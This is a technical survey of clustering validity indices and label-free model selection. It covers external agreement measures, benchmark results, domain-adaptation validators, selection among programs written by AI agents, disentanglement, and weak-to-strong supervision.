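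An index can also favour the algorithm that optimises nearly the same quantity. The data fix the total $B + W$, so for a given $K$ the grouping with the highest Calinski–Harabasz index has the smallest $W$, which is the quantity k-means is designed to minimise. If an analyst uses this index to compare k-means with a method that looks for dense regions, and both return the same number of groups, k-means has an advantage even if its grouping is no closer to the truth. In the plant example, k-means would return the columns and the index would favour that grouping.

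This shared objective doesn't help with the choice of $K$. When Simpson and colleagues compared 26 indices, Calinski–Harabasz ranked only seventh at choosing among k-means groupings with different values of $K$.

### Measuring agreement with known groups

To find out how often an internal index goes wrong, researchers apply it to data with known groups and use external indices to measure how closely the chosen grouping matches them. Many external indices count pairs of points. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, $n_{00}$ the number that are apart in both, $n_{10}$ the number together only in the true grouping, and $n_{01}$ the number together only in the candidate. Two popular measures are

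$$\text{Rand} = \frac{n_{11}+n_{00}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}+n_{00}}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}.$$

If the botanist compares the columns with the true rows, each kind of pair makes up about a quarter of the total. The Rand index is 0.50 and the Jaccard index 0.33, although knowing a plant's column reveals nothing about its row. The *adjusted Rand index* subtracts the agreement expected by chance. With $N$ pairs in all,

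$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{11}-E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[(n_{11}+n_{10})+(n_{11}+n_{01})\right]-E}, \qquad E = \frac{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{11}+n_{01})}{N}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings. For the rows and columns it is zero to two decimals.

A second family of measures comes from information theory. If $p_k$ is the share of points in group $k$, the entropy of a grouping $A$ is $H(A) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, and the mutual information of two groupings is

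$$M(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B),$$

where $H(A,B)$ is the entropy of the combined labels. It measures how much knowing a point's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. Dividing by the average of the two entropies gives *normalised mutual information*, which tends to be too high for groupings into many small groups. *Adjusted mutual information* corrects for this by subtracting the value expected by chance, $\mathbb{E}[M]$:

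$$\text{AMI} = \frac{M(A,B) - \mathbb{E}[M]}{\frac{1}{2}[H(A)+H(B)] - \mathbb{E}[M]}.$$

The unadjusted measures are also biased towards certain numbers of groups. *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices* (Lei, Bezdek and colleagues, 2016) tested this by assigning 100,000 objects at random to five "true" groups, then generating random candidates with 2 to 15 groups. No candidate was better than another, but the average Rand index rose with the number of groups and the average Jaccard index fell. When 80% of the objects were in one of the five true groups, the bias of the Rand index reversed, and its average was highest for two groups.

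The reversal follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share $P$ of all pairs is together in the true grouping and a share $q$ in a random candidate. The expected Rand index is then

$$Pq + (1-P)(1-q) = (1-P) + (2P-1)q.$$

More groups mean a smaller $q$, which raises the Rand index if $P$ is below one half and lowers it if $P$ is above one half. With five equal groups, $P$ is 0.2, and the expected Rand index is 0.50 for two equal random groups and 0.76 for fifteen equal random groups. With one group of 80% and four of 5%, $P$ is 0.65, and the expected index falls from 0.50 for two random groups to 0.37 for fifteen.

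The adjusted Rand index showed no such preference in these experiments, but Lei and colleagues produced one by copying one true group into every candidate grouping and assigning only the remaining objects at random. As the number of groups in the candidate increased, the index then rose for one true grouping and fell for another. They caution that groupings from real clustering algorithms may not show the same biases as random ones.

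External indices also rank real groupings differently. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2021), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, ran eight algorithms on 16 real datasets and compared pairs of algorithms by how close their results came to the reference groups. The adjusted Rand index and the *variation of information*, a distance based on the same entropies as mutual information, ranked the two algorithms in opposite order in 37.6% of cases.

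A live test at a news service allowed the indices to be checked against user preferences. The test compared two algorithms for grouping articles about the same event. Adjusted mutual information favoured the first (0.78 against 0.75), as did the plain Rand index. The adjusted Rand index (0.62 against 0.60) and most other measures favoured the second, which users also preferred. This is a single comparison, but it shows that correcting an index for chance, as adjusted mutual information does, does not guarantee the right choice.

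Gösgens and colleagues recommend choosing an external index by its mathematical properties. They consider the most important to be a *constant baseline*, which means the index does not favour a candidate merely because its groups are large or small. Only two of the dozens of pair-counting indices they examined had every property on their list except being a distance. One is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists that record whether each pair of points is grouped together. Few researchers use either index to evaluate clusterings.

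### How often the indices find the best grouping

Early benchmarks counted how often an index selected the true number of groups. This can reward the wrong choice, since an algorithm may produce a poor grouping with the right number of groups. Simpson and colleagues show a dataset with four true groups where k-means produced a better grouping with three than with four. They therefore judged each index by whether it picked the candidate grouping closest to the true one, and by how well it ranked the rest.

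Their benchmark tested 26 indices on 16,177 new artificial datasets and 972 simpler ones from an earlier study. The new datasets had 2 to 50 groups, 2 to 200 dimensions and at most 1,000 points before any added noise. Some had overlapping groups, groups of unequal size or an extra 10% of points scattered at random. Eight algorithms, including k-means and several that build a hierarchy of groups, clustered each dataset into different numbers of groups. The researchers ranked the results by quality using the sum of their ranks on six external indices, so that no single index would decide the order. As with a set of reward models, combining the indices reduces only the errors they do not share.

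The table shows how often each index and the combined external ranking put the same grouping first, and their mean rank correlation on the new data. The last four rows are density-based indices.

| Index | Same pick, simpler data | Same pick, new data | Rank correlation, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 79.6% | 57.2% | 0.69 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 83.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 54.0% | 47.6% | 0.32 |
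| Dunn | 63.2% | 39.7% | 0.10 |
| DBCV | 79.6% | 54.5% | 0.62 |
| LCCV | 47.9% | 33.6% | 0.21 |
| CVDD | 69.4% | 22.5% | 0.11 |
| SSDD | 24.2% | 14.2% | 0.01 |

On the new data, no index picked the best grouping more often than the silhouette, which still missed it in more than four cases out of ten. How much a miss matters depends on how well the index ranks the other candidates. In one example, the silhouette and the Dunn index both ranked the true grouping first. If the algorithm had not produced that grouping, choosing by silhouette would have led to one with a Jaccard index of nearly 0.9 and choosing by Dunn to one below 0.6, so the selection regret would have been several times as large with Dunn.

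Fixing the number of groups in advance did not make the choice much easier. When all candidates had the true number of groups, the silhouette picked the best one in 55.5% of cases. This fell to 34.0% with 30% too few groups and 38.7% with 30% too many. The point-biserial index, which correlates the distance between two points with whether they are in different groups, fell less when there were too few groups, from 59.7% to 54.4%. The Ratkowsky–Lance index had a rank correlation of only 0.09 when the number of groups varied, mostly because it favoured few groups, and 0.68 when the number was fixed at the true value.

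The indices' performance also depended on which algorithm produced the candidate clusterings. CDbw, which combines density with distance, had the highest rank correlation for three hierarchical methods, reaching 0.88 for one. For spectral clustering, which first transforms the data using a table of similarities, it came eleventh with 0.44. Random background points lowered the correlation of Calinski–Harabasz from 0.66 to 0.52 and its rank from third to seventh, while the correlation of DBCV hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61) and its rank rose to second.

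DBCV (density-based clustering validation) is meant for groups of any shape. It compares the density of the sparsest stretch one has to cross to get from one part of a group to another with the density of the region between the group and its neighbours. A ring can score well because a dense path runs all the way round it. The other three density-based indices in the table agreed with the external ranking less often than the Dunn index did.

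All groups in the new datasets were round, which favoured indices that reward compactness, so the benchmark does not settle how useful density-based indices are. The researchers also discarded 11.5% of the sets of candidates because they contained no grouping with an adjusted Rand index of at least 0.6. An analyst with unlabelled data cannot tell whether any candidate is that good, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high.

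The index that Shamsi and Beheshti propose, *Central Description Length*, came after this benchmark. It estimates how far the centres of the proposed groups lie from the true centres. For a proposed group with $n_k$ points, let $Y_k$ be the sum of squared distances from the points to the group's centre, and $Z_k$ the sum of squared distances from that centre to the true centre of each point. Only $Y_k$ is observable. If points scatter around their true centres with total variance $v$, the expected values are

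$$\mathbb{E}[Y_k] = \Delta_k + (n_k - 1)v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z_k] = \Delta_k + v,$$

where $\Delta_k$ measures how far apart the true centres within the proposed group are. Merging two true groups makes $\Delta_k$ large, while splitting a true group adds another $v$ to the total. The sum of the $Z_k$ should therefore be smallest near the true grouping. Shamsi and Beheshti use the observed $Y_k$ to calculate a cautious upper limit for this sum, and choose the grouping with the lowest limit. They have to estimate $v$ from the proposed groups themselves, however. If a group merges two true ones, its measured scatter already includes the distance between them, which can hide part of the error.

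On five artificial datasets, several with irregular shapes, and with three clustering algorithms, the index led to the true number of groups in all 15 combinations. The silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz each did so in 2. The comparison did not include DBCV, which also targets irregular shapes. On three collections of images, represented by neural network outputs, the index's choices had the highest adjusted Rand index in all nine comparisons, but the values were low. For handwritten digits clustered with k-means, the value was 0.41, compared with at most 0.37 for the other indices.

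Shamsi and Beheshti also report normalised variation of information for the images. They define lower values as better and write that the new index had the lowest value in most cases, but their tables show it with the highest value in all nine cases. Either the two external measures contradict each other throughout, or the tables use the opposite convention. Simpson and colleagues warn that studies introducing a new index tend to focus on areas where it is strong, so the results need an independent test.

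### Whether one index can be right for all data

Jon Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) examines what one could demand of a clustering method in general. He treats a method as a function that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping, and considers three conditions:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same number does not change the grouping.
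- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- **Consistency:** if distances within the returned groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the method returns the same grouping.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method satisfies richness, scale invariance and consistency together. If a method did, then by richness there would be a set of distances $d_1$ for which it puts every point in its own group, and a set $d_2$ for which it returns some other grouping. By scale invariance, it would still return that other grouping after all distances in $d_2$ are multiplied by a number large enough that each exceeds the corresponding distance in $d_1$. But these new distances can also be obtained from $d_1$ by increasing distances between groups, since every point is its own group under $d_1$. By consistency,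 the method would therefore have to put every point in its own group, which is a contradiction.

Kleinberg showed that any two of the conditions are compatible by using *single linkage*, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest points are closest. This method violates only richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, only scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

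Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the contradiction comes from applying the conditions to methods. They instead applied the conditions to quality measures, which score each grouping. Consistency then requires only that a grouping's score does not fall when its groups become tighter and further apart. Another grouping's score may rise even more and overtake it, so the best grouping can change without violating the condition. They gave several measures that satisfy all three revised conditions.

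The Dunn index also satisfies these conditions if we exclude the groupings that put every point in its own group or all points in one group. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the index unchanged, and making groups tighter or better separated cannot lower it. Any other grouping scores best if all distances within its groups are set to 1 and all distances between them to 10. Yet the Dunn index ranked groupings poorly in the benchmark and favours the wrong grouping of the plants. The conditions rule out some absurd behaviour but don't identify a measure that suits a particular task. Scale invariance, for instance, covers a change of unit for all distances at once, but doesn't cover changing only leaf length from millimetres to centimetres.

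Christian Hennig argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that the data alone do not determine a single true grouping, and that what counts as a good one depends on its purpose. A botanist identifying species needs the rows, but a gardener who wants to know which plants grew in the shade needs the columns, so for the gardener the 0.90 is the right answer. Hennig suggests that analysts first decide which features matter for their purpose, such as small distances within groups or clear gaps between them, and then choose measurements and indices to match. In later work he proposed measuring these features separately, comparing each with its values for random groupings of the same data, and combining them with weights that reflect the purpose.

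Benchmarks also depend on a purpose. Simpson and colleagues count a grouping as correct if it recovers the distributions that generated the points, and they defend this criterion because most of the indices they test assume the same view of clusters. On real data, researchers often use existing class labels as the true groups, but those classes may not form clusters in the measurements. An index that does well in such a test can recover one particular set of labels, and an analyst with a different purpose may need an index that did worse.

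## Clustering indices and related scores applied to neural networks

A neural network that classifies images sorts them into groups, so a developer without labels can judge it with a validity index. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and its last layer turns the features into a probability for each class. The developer can treat the features as measurements and the predicted classes as clusters, and apply the silhouette formula as in the plant example. They compute the silhouette for every checkpoint on the same unlabelled images and keep the checkpoint with the highest value.

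This procedure assumes that images of one class lie close together in the feature space and far from images of other classes. A checkpoint that separates the classes well should then produce compact groups, with few images near the borders between them, where mistakes are most likely.

### Each network supplies its own measurements

Cluster analysis uses an index to compare different groupings of the same points. The botanist's rows and columns were two ways of dividing the same 400 plants, with fixed measurements, and changing the unit for leaf length still reversed the choice. But each checkpoint computes its own features, so comparing the silhouette scores of two checkpoints is like comparing a grouping of plants measured in millimetres with one measured in centimetres.

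Training can also raise a clustering index by moving the features. If a network places all the images it assigns to a class at a single point, and uses a different point for each class, its silhouette is 1 whether or not those assignments are correct. As the features approach this arrangement, the Calinski–Harabasz index grows without limit, because it is divided by the scatter within groups, which falls to zero.

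### Six label-free scores

Most of these scores come from research on *unsupervised domain adaptation*, in which researchers train a model on labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from the *target*, the setting where the model will be used. They use the term *validator* for a score that is used to choose among the resulting checkpoints.

The simplest score is the average *entropy* of the predictions. If $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $i$, and there are $N$ images, it is

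$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i), \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}.$$

Lower is better, on the assumption that a well-adapted network is confident. But a network that confidently assigns every image to the same class also has an entropy of zero. *Information maximisation* therefore adds a reward for using all the classes. With $\bar{p}$ as the average prediction over all images, the score is

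$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i),$$

and higher is better. The *batch nuclear norm* rewards the same two properties. It arranges the predictions in a table with one row per image and one column per class, and adds up the table's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions.

The other three scores use the features. A common version of the silhouette takes its groups from k-means instead of the predicted classes, so it ignores the predictions. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) proposed ClassAMI as an improvement. ClassAMI is the adjusted mutual information between the k-means clusters of the features and the predicted classes. It is high when the last layer divides the images where there is a gap in the features.

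*Soft neighbourhood density* measures how many close neighbours each image has. With features $f_i$ scaled to length 1, it converts the similarities between image $i$ and all the others into weights and averages their entropy:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{f_i \cdot f_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{f_i \cdot f_k/\tau}}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\log w_{ij}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Higher values of the score are meant to indicate better clustering.

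Suppose a hospital has 100 unlabelled scans, 50 from ill patients and 50 from healthy ones, and each of two scanners took half of the scans in each group. Network A responds to signs of the illness. It assigns 50 scans to each class, each with a probability of 0.9, and classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. Network B separates the scans by scanner, with complete certainty. Network C classifies every scan as healthy, also with complete certainty. A's features form four tight clumps of 25 scans, two neighbouring clumps for each class. B's form two clumps, and C's all lie at almost the same point. The table assumes an angle of 60 degrees between the two clumps of a class in A, right angles between classes, and $\tau = 0.05$.

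| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (unknown to the developer) | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Information maximisation | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Batch nuclear norm | 12.7 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Silhouette of predicted classes | 0.64 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Adjusted mutual information | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

B beats A on five of the six scores and ties on the sixth, although its predictions are unrelated to the illness. It has found the equivalent of the botanist's columns, and more scans of the same kind would leave it ahead. C ranks last or gets no rating on four of the scores, but it ties with B on entropy and ranks highest of all on soft neighbourhood density.

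### A million checkpoints

Musgrave and colleagues tested how well such scores rank real checkpoints. They used 31 adaptation tasks, such as adapting from clip art to photographs, and ten adaptation algorithms with 100 random settings each. They saved 20 checkpoints per run and repeated most tasks with a second choice of feature layer, for a total of a million checkpoints.

Their measure of success was a rank correlation that gives more weight to checkpoints with a high score or high accuracy. An ordinary rank correlation can be close to 1 even if the highest-scoring checkpoint, which the developer would keep, is useless. In adaptation from artworks to photographs, the silhouette had an ordinary correlation of 0.59 with accuracy but a weighted correlation of zero, because the least accurate checkpoints had the highest silhouettes.

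The best score depended on the algorithm. ClassAMI ranked the checkpoints best for three of the ten algorithms, the batch nuclear norm for one, and accuracy on labelled source images for the other six. Even with the best score for each algorithm, the chosen models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than models chosen with target labels. Soft neighbourhood density performed worst of all the scores.

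On DomainNet126, a collection of clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches, source accuracy ranked most checkpoints sensibly but wrongly put the runs' starting model first. Musgrave and colleagues call this model "untrained", meaning that it had learned from source images but had not yet been adapted to the target. Adaptation probably lowers source accuracy slightly, so the starting model had an advantage.

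For six algorithms, choosing by source accuracy therefore undid the adaptation on nearly all 12 tasks. The starting model classified 50.3% of the target images correctly on average, while the best runs of DANN, one of the six, reached 57.2%.

ClassAMI also selected poor runs on handwritten digits, where the task was to adapt from plain to coloured backgrounds. With an algorithm that trains on the batch nuclear norm, the selected runs had an average accuracy of 24.8%, compared with 57.6% for the starting model and 63.3% for the algorithm's best runs.

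### Compactness and agreement

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 scores on 21 adaptation tasks with six algorithms. The target images were split into three parts, for adaptation, selection and final testing. The best scores led to better model choices when computed on images not used for adaptation, a precaution often missing from earlier studies.

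The table shows some of the scores. The last column comes from a second experiment on 12 tasks, with three algorithms that had no access to the source images during adaptation. V-measure is another name for normalised mutual information, computed here between two groupings of the target images.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy | Accuracy of chosen models | Accuracy without source images |
|---|---|---|---|
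| V-measure | 0.65 | 66.3% | 61.3% |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.62 | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Source accuracy | 0.50 | 65.6% | – |
| Information maximisation | 0.36 | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Batch nuclear norm | 0.35 | 64.3% | 58.3% |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Silhouette | 0.01 | 50.0% | 20.3% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | −0.15 | 34.5% | 56.8% |
| Calinski–Harabasz | −0.60 | 25.9% | 16.8% |
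| *No adaptation* | – | 63.5% | 56.5% |
| *Best candidate* | – | 69.9% | 64.9% |

Selecting by the silhouette or the Calinski–Harabasz index, which were among the better indices for ordinary clustering, gave far worse results here than leaving the model unadapted. Both indices reward compact groups, which a network can produce by collapsing its features. V-measure and adjusted mutual information are high only when two groupings match, which is harder to achieve by accident. This difference is a plausible explanation for the results in the table, but the experiment did not test it.

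Agreement between groupings does not guarantee accuracy either. Without source images, V-measure had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy, even though the models selected by it were good on average. For one algorithm, AAD, selecting by V-measure gave an average accuracy of 60.2%, while selecting by the adjusted Rand index, which also measures agreement, gave 1.6%, about the same as guessing among the tasks' 65 classes. The unadapted model was always among the candidates, but selecting by the adjusted Rand index still missed it.

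### Choosing a model for another hospital

Xiong and colleagues tried 13 existing criteria on brain scans and chest X-rays, and DEV-N performed best overall. DEV-N averages the model's errors on labelled source scans, giving more weight to scans that resemble the target data. The models selected with it had an average accuracy of 81.5%.

No criterion was reliable for both kinds of image. Of the five that did best overall, information maximisation ranked first on the X-rays and last on the brain scans. Its worst result was 70.6%, on a task where the best candidate reached 94.2%.

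One possible cause is that information maximisation gives higher scores to networks that predict all classes equally often. In that task, the source collection had 200 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 221 healthy people, but the target had 85 and 431. A network that classified every target scan correctly and with certainty would score 0.45, while one that confidently classified half the scans as Alzheimer's would score 0.69. This can be only part of the explanation, since information maximisation chose models with 81.4% accuracy on the same target with a different source collection.

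The group's own method combines the criteria and raised the average to 84.5%. For each adaptation algorithm, the researchers picked one checkpoint with each criterion. They averaged the predictions of all these checkpoints to get a reference answer for each scan, then kept the candidate that agreed with the reference most often, giving ill and healthy people equal weight.

Using each criterion to pick from all the algorithms' checkpoints at once, rather than separately for each algorithm, lowered accuracy to 81.7%, below the 83.0% from averaging every candidate without using the criteria. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a criterion may mostly pick models trained on a similar objective. The batch nuclear norm, for example, was both a selection criterion and the training objective of one of the algorithms. Like a reward model, such a criterion is less informative about a model that training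 has already pushed towards a high score.

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, covers more than 80,000 models trained on eleven adaptation tasks, including adaptation from one type of eye image to another. Good candidates usually existed. The best one for each task had an average accuracy of 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained with target labels. But even when the researchers used the true diagnoses to pick the best criterion for each task, the chosen models were on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best candidates. A hospital has to pick its criterion without those diagnoses and should expect to lose more accuracy. Both studies cover only tasks with two classes.

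### Programs written by AI agents

The candidates in these experiments differed in their training but shared much of their design. Lin and colleagues tested label-free scores on a more varied pool, the image classification programs that their AI agents had written. In 8 of 12 settings, the agents' best program beat the best of six methods designed by people.

The researchers collected 16,977 trained programs in a public benchmark, ProgramSelectBench. Of these, 4,248 came from the human-designed methods and the rest from agents. They trained each program on three sets of labelled images and counted each result as a separate candidate.

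Some agents received feedback from a few labelled images that the researchers had set aside. Others received the average of eight label-free scores, each rescaled to 0–1. Four of these scores measure agreement between groupings (adjusted mutual information, the adjusted Rand index, V-measure and the Fowlkes–Mallows index). The other four are the silhouette, the batch nuclear norm, soft neighbourhood density and RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions the features use. The researchers chose among the agents' programs by the same feedback score that had guided the search. For the human-designed methods, they chose the program with the best average rank on the label-free scores.

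The table gives the selection regret in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller number of labelled training images, and the second is for the larger.

| Task | Human-designed, label-free rank | Agents, label-free average | Agents, labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 3.4 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 10.7 | 0.7 / 2.3 |
| Scenes | 4.7 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 3.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Satellite images | 14.6 / 1.9 | 14.4 / 2.3 | – / 10.4 |
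| Eye disease | 23.9 / 42.7 | 24.1 / 18.6 | 38.1 / 47.3 |
| Counting objects | 15.6 / 20.3 | 13.6 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 |
| Driving scenes | 9.1 / 17.5 | 10.5 / 21.0 | 8.2 / 19.8 |

Choosing by label-free scores therefore lost between 1.7 and 42.7 points for human-designed programs and between 1.9 and 24.1 points for the agents' programs. The largest loss in the table came from the labelled images.

Label-free selection tended to do worse where the classes are steps on a scale, such as stages of a disease, numbers of objects or distances to a car. Neighbouring steps may have no gap between them in the feature space, and the features may cluster by something else, such as lighting. On the eye disease and driving tasks, both kinds of feedback could correlate negatively with test accuracy.

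In the eye disease task, the labelled images were evenly divided among the stages, but nearly three quarters of the images in the public collection they come from show no disease. A program that always answered "no disease" would therefore come close to the best program's 73.5%. It would do poorly on scores that reward using every class and on a validation set with equal numbers from each stage, which may be why the labelled images were no better a guide.

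A score could also be reliable for one pool of programs but not for another on the same task. For counting objects, selecting by any of three agreement indices lost no more than 3 points when the agents had searched with labelled feedback. When they had searched with the label-free average, which includes these indices, the losses were 15 and 39 points. The larger losses seem to come from selecting by a score that had already guided the search.

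Some scores could not separate the candidates, because several agents' programs took the same features from an existing network and differed only in how they classified those features. A score computed from the features alone is the same for all these programs, however much their accuracy differs.

### Labels for training or for selection

A developer with a few labels could keep some for selecting the model. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of using a fixed number of labels. One trained on all of them and selected by label-free scores, and the other trained on half and used the other half for selection.

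Using half for selection raised the accuracy of the chosen program by 19 to 26 points on the eye disease task and by 0 to 15 points on driving scenes, depending on how the researchers picked the images to label. On the other four tasks, every picking method lowered accuracy, usually by 1 to 8 points but in one case by 29. With simple random picking, the changes were +26.1 and +10.0 points on the first two tasks and between −0.8 and −5.8 on the rest.

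Using the labels for selection gives better results on average over the six tasks, but two tasks account for all of the gain. Whether this is the better use of the labels depends on whether the label-free scores work on the task, which the developer cannot learn from those scores.

### Why more candidates can widen the gap

Lin and colleagues expect that better agents will not solve the selection problem and may make it worse, because an agent that writes more programs can increase the distance between the best program and the chosen one. In the normal model, the expected regret with $k$ candidates is

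$$m_k\,\sigma_q\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_s}\right).$$

With unlimited data and the standard deviations used earlier (2 points for quality and 1.5 for bias), regret grows from 0.6 points with ten candidates to 1.0 with a hundred and 1.3 with a thousand. Going from ten candidates to a thousand still improves the chosen program by 2.7 points, so a developer with a moderately biased score benefits from more candidates even though regret grows.

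If the score is unrelated to quality, the expected quality of the chosen program stays at the mean, so the agents' extra work is wasted and the regret is 3.1, 5.0 and 6.5 points. If the correlation is negative, as it could be on the eye disease task, more candidates make the chosen program worse.

### When the data cannot decide

Label-free selection faces a mathematical obstacle in research on *disentangled representations*. The underlying idea is that a few independent factors, such as an object's position, size and colour, determine what an image looks like. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate.

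Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot identify such a representation without further assumptions about the models and the data. Suppose an image depends on two independent factors $a$ and $b$ with standard normal distributions. Now define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

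These are also independent standard normal variables, and together they determine $a$ and $b$. A model that generates images from $u$ and $v$ can therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies as one that uses $a$ and $b$. But changing $a$ alone changes both $u$ and $v$, so $u$ and $v$ mix the factors completely. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors, whether or not their distributions are normal. A score that measures only how well a model accounts for the images is therefore the same for these mixtures as for the original factors.

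Real images and training methods may have enough structure to favour the right representation anyway, so Locatello and colleagues also tested selection in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six methods, six strengths of each method's penalty and 50 seeds. They compared label-free scores, such as how accurately a model reconstructed its input images, with six measures of disentanglement that use the known factors. Some correlations were substantial, but they followed no consistent pattern across datasets and measures.

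Choosing good settings on a labelled dataset and reusing them elsewhere helped little. With a new seed but the same dataset and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly drawn model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed. Reuse helped little partly because the method and its penalty together explained only 59% of the variation in disentanglement. The rest came from the seed, so even the right settings often produced a poor model. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended study with over 14,000 models and eight datasets, came to the same conclusion about selection without labels.

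### When the analogy is useful

The analogy with clustering is closest when all candidates use the same fixed features and differ only in how they divide the images. An index computed from the predicted classes then compares groupings of the same points, as it was designed to do, and no candidate can improve its score by collapsing its features. The developer still needs a reason to think that the classes form clusters in those features. Kinds of scene are more likely to do so than stages of a disease, and a few labelled images from each class are enough for a first check.

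If each candidate has learned its own features, an agreement index such as V-measure is better than a compactness index, unless training optimized a similar score. Counting how many images a candidate assigns to each class is also useful, because it makes a network like C easy to spot immediately, though not one like B.

Developers can rely less on the score if they use a training algorithm that produces fewer bad checkpoints, because even a blind choice is then safer. In Ericsson and colleagues' main experiment, 48% of the checkpoints from the algorithm based on the batch nuclear norm were better than the unadapted model, compared with 15% for the MCD algorithm.

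## Weak labels and consistency scores when people cannot check the answers

A hospital without diagnoses for its scans could pay radiologists to provide them, but paying experts does not always produce correct labels. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to judge whether the code is safe, however long they study it. The developer can then train the model on a weaker supervisor's judgments, which are often wrong, or use no judgments and look for answers that are consistent with one another. Either way, the developer has no correct labels for choosing a checkpoint.

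### A small model in the role of the human

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation at OpenAI by having small language models supervise large ones. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of the examples, then used it to label the other half. They fine-tuned a larger model, the *student*, on these *weak labels*, and another copy of the same model on correct labels to measure the best performance it could reach.

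Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where each term is an accuracy on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 70% right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Like selection regret, PGR requires gold labels.

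Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the task of predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

### Stopping before the student copies the supervisor

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues conclude that the student was learning the supervisor's errors. Ordinary overfitting to repeated examples can't explain the drop, because no example had been repeated yet.

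Picking the best checkpoint in each run by the correct test labels shows how much a better stopping point could gain. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR by 15 percentage points over the final model and by 10 points over stopping by accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore gained roughly 5 points, a third of what was available. On the preference task, correct labels gained about 5 points over the final model. These figures are slightly too high because the chosen checkpoints did best partly by luck on the test labels. PGR is the share of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling that the model recovers, so if that gap is 20 points, a 10-point gain in PGR is 2 points of accuracy.

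A small calculation shows why held-out weak labels are a biased criterion. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the supervisor is right on a share $a$ of them. The student agrees with the supervisor on a share $u$ of the questions the supervisor gets right and a share $v$ of those it gets wrong. Then

$$\text{score on weak labels} = au + (1-a)v, \qquad \text{accuracy} = au + (1-a)(1-v).$$

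The criterion bias is the difference, $(1-a)(2v-1)$, which grows as the student repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes. The table uses invented figures, with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and a ceiling of 90%.

| Checkpoint | Agreement where supervisor is right | Agreement where supervisor is wrong | Score on weak labels | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 50% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.58 |
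| Late | 98% | 80% | 92.6% | 74.6% | 0.23 |
| Perfect copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0 |

A developer who selects by weak labels would prefer the late checkpoint to the early one, and a perfect copy of the supervisor to both. A larger validation set labeled by the same supervisor would only make this choice more certain.

Weak labels can mislead selection when the student can predict the supervisor's errors. If those errors were random, no student could predict them on new questions. A student with accuracy $q$ would then score $0.3 + 0.4q$ on the weak labels, so the most accurate checkpoint would have the highest expected score, and more labels would help identify it. Held-out weak labels can also reveal that a student has memorised individual training examples, which may explain why they were somewhat useful in the experiments.

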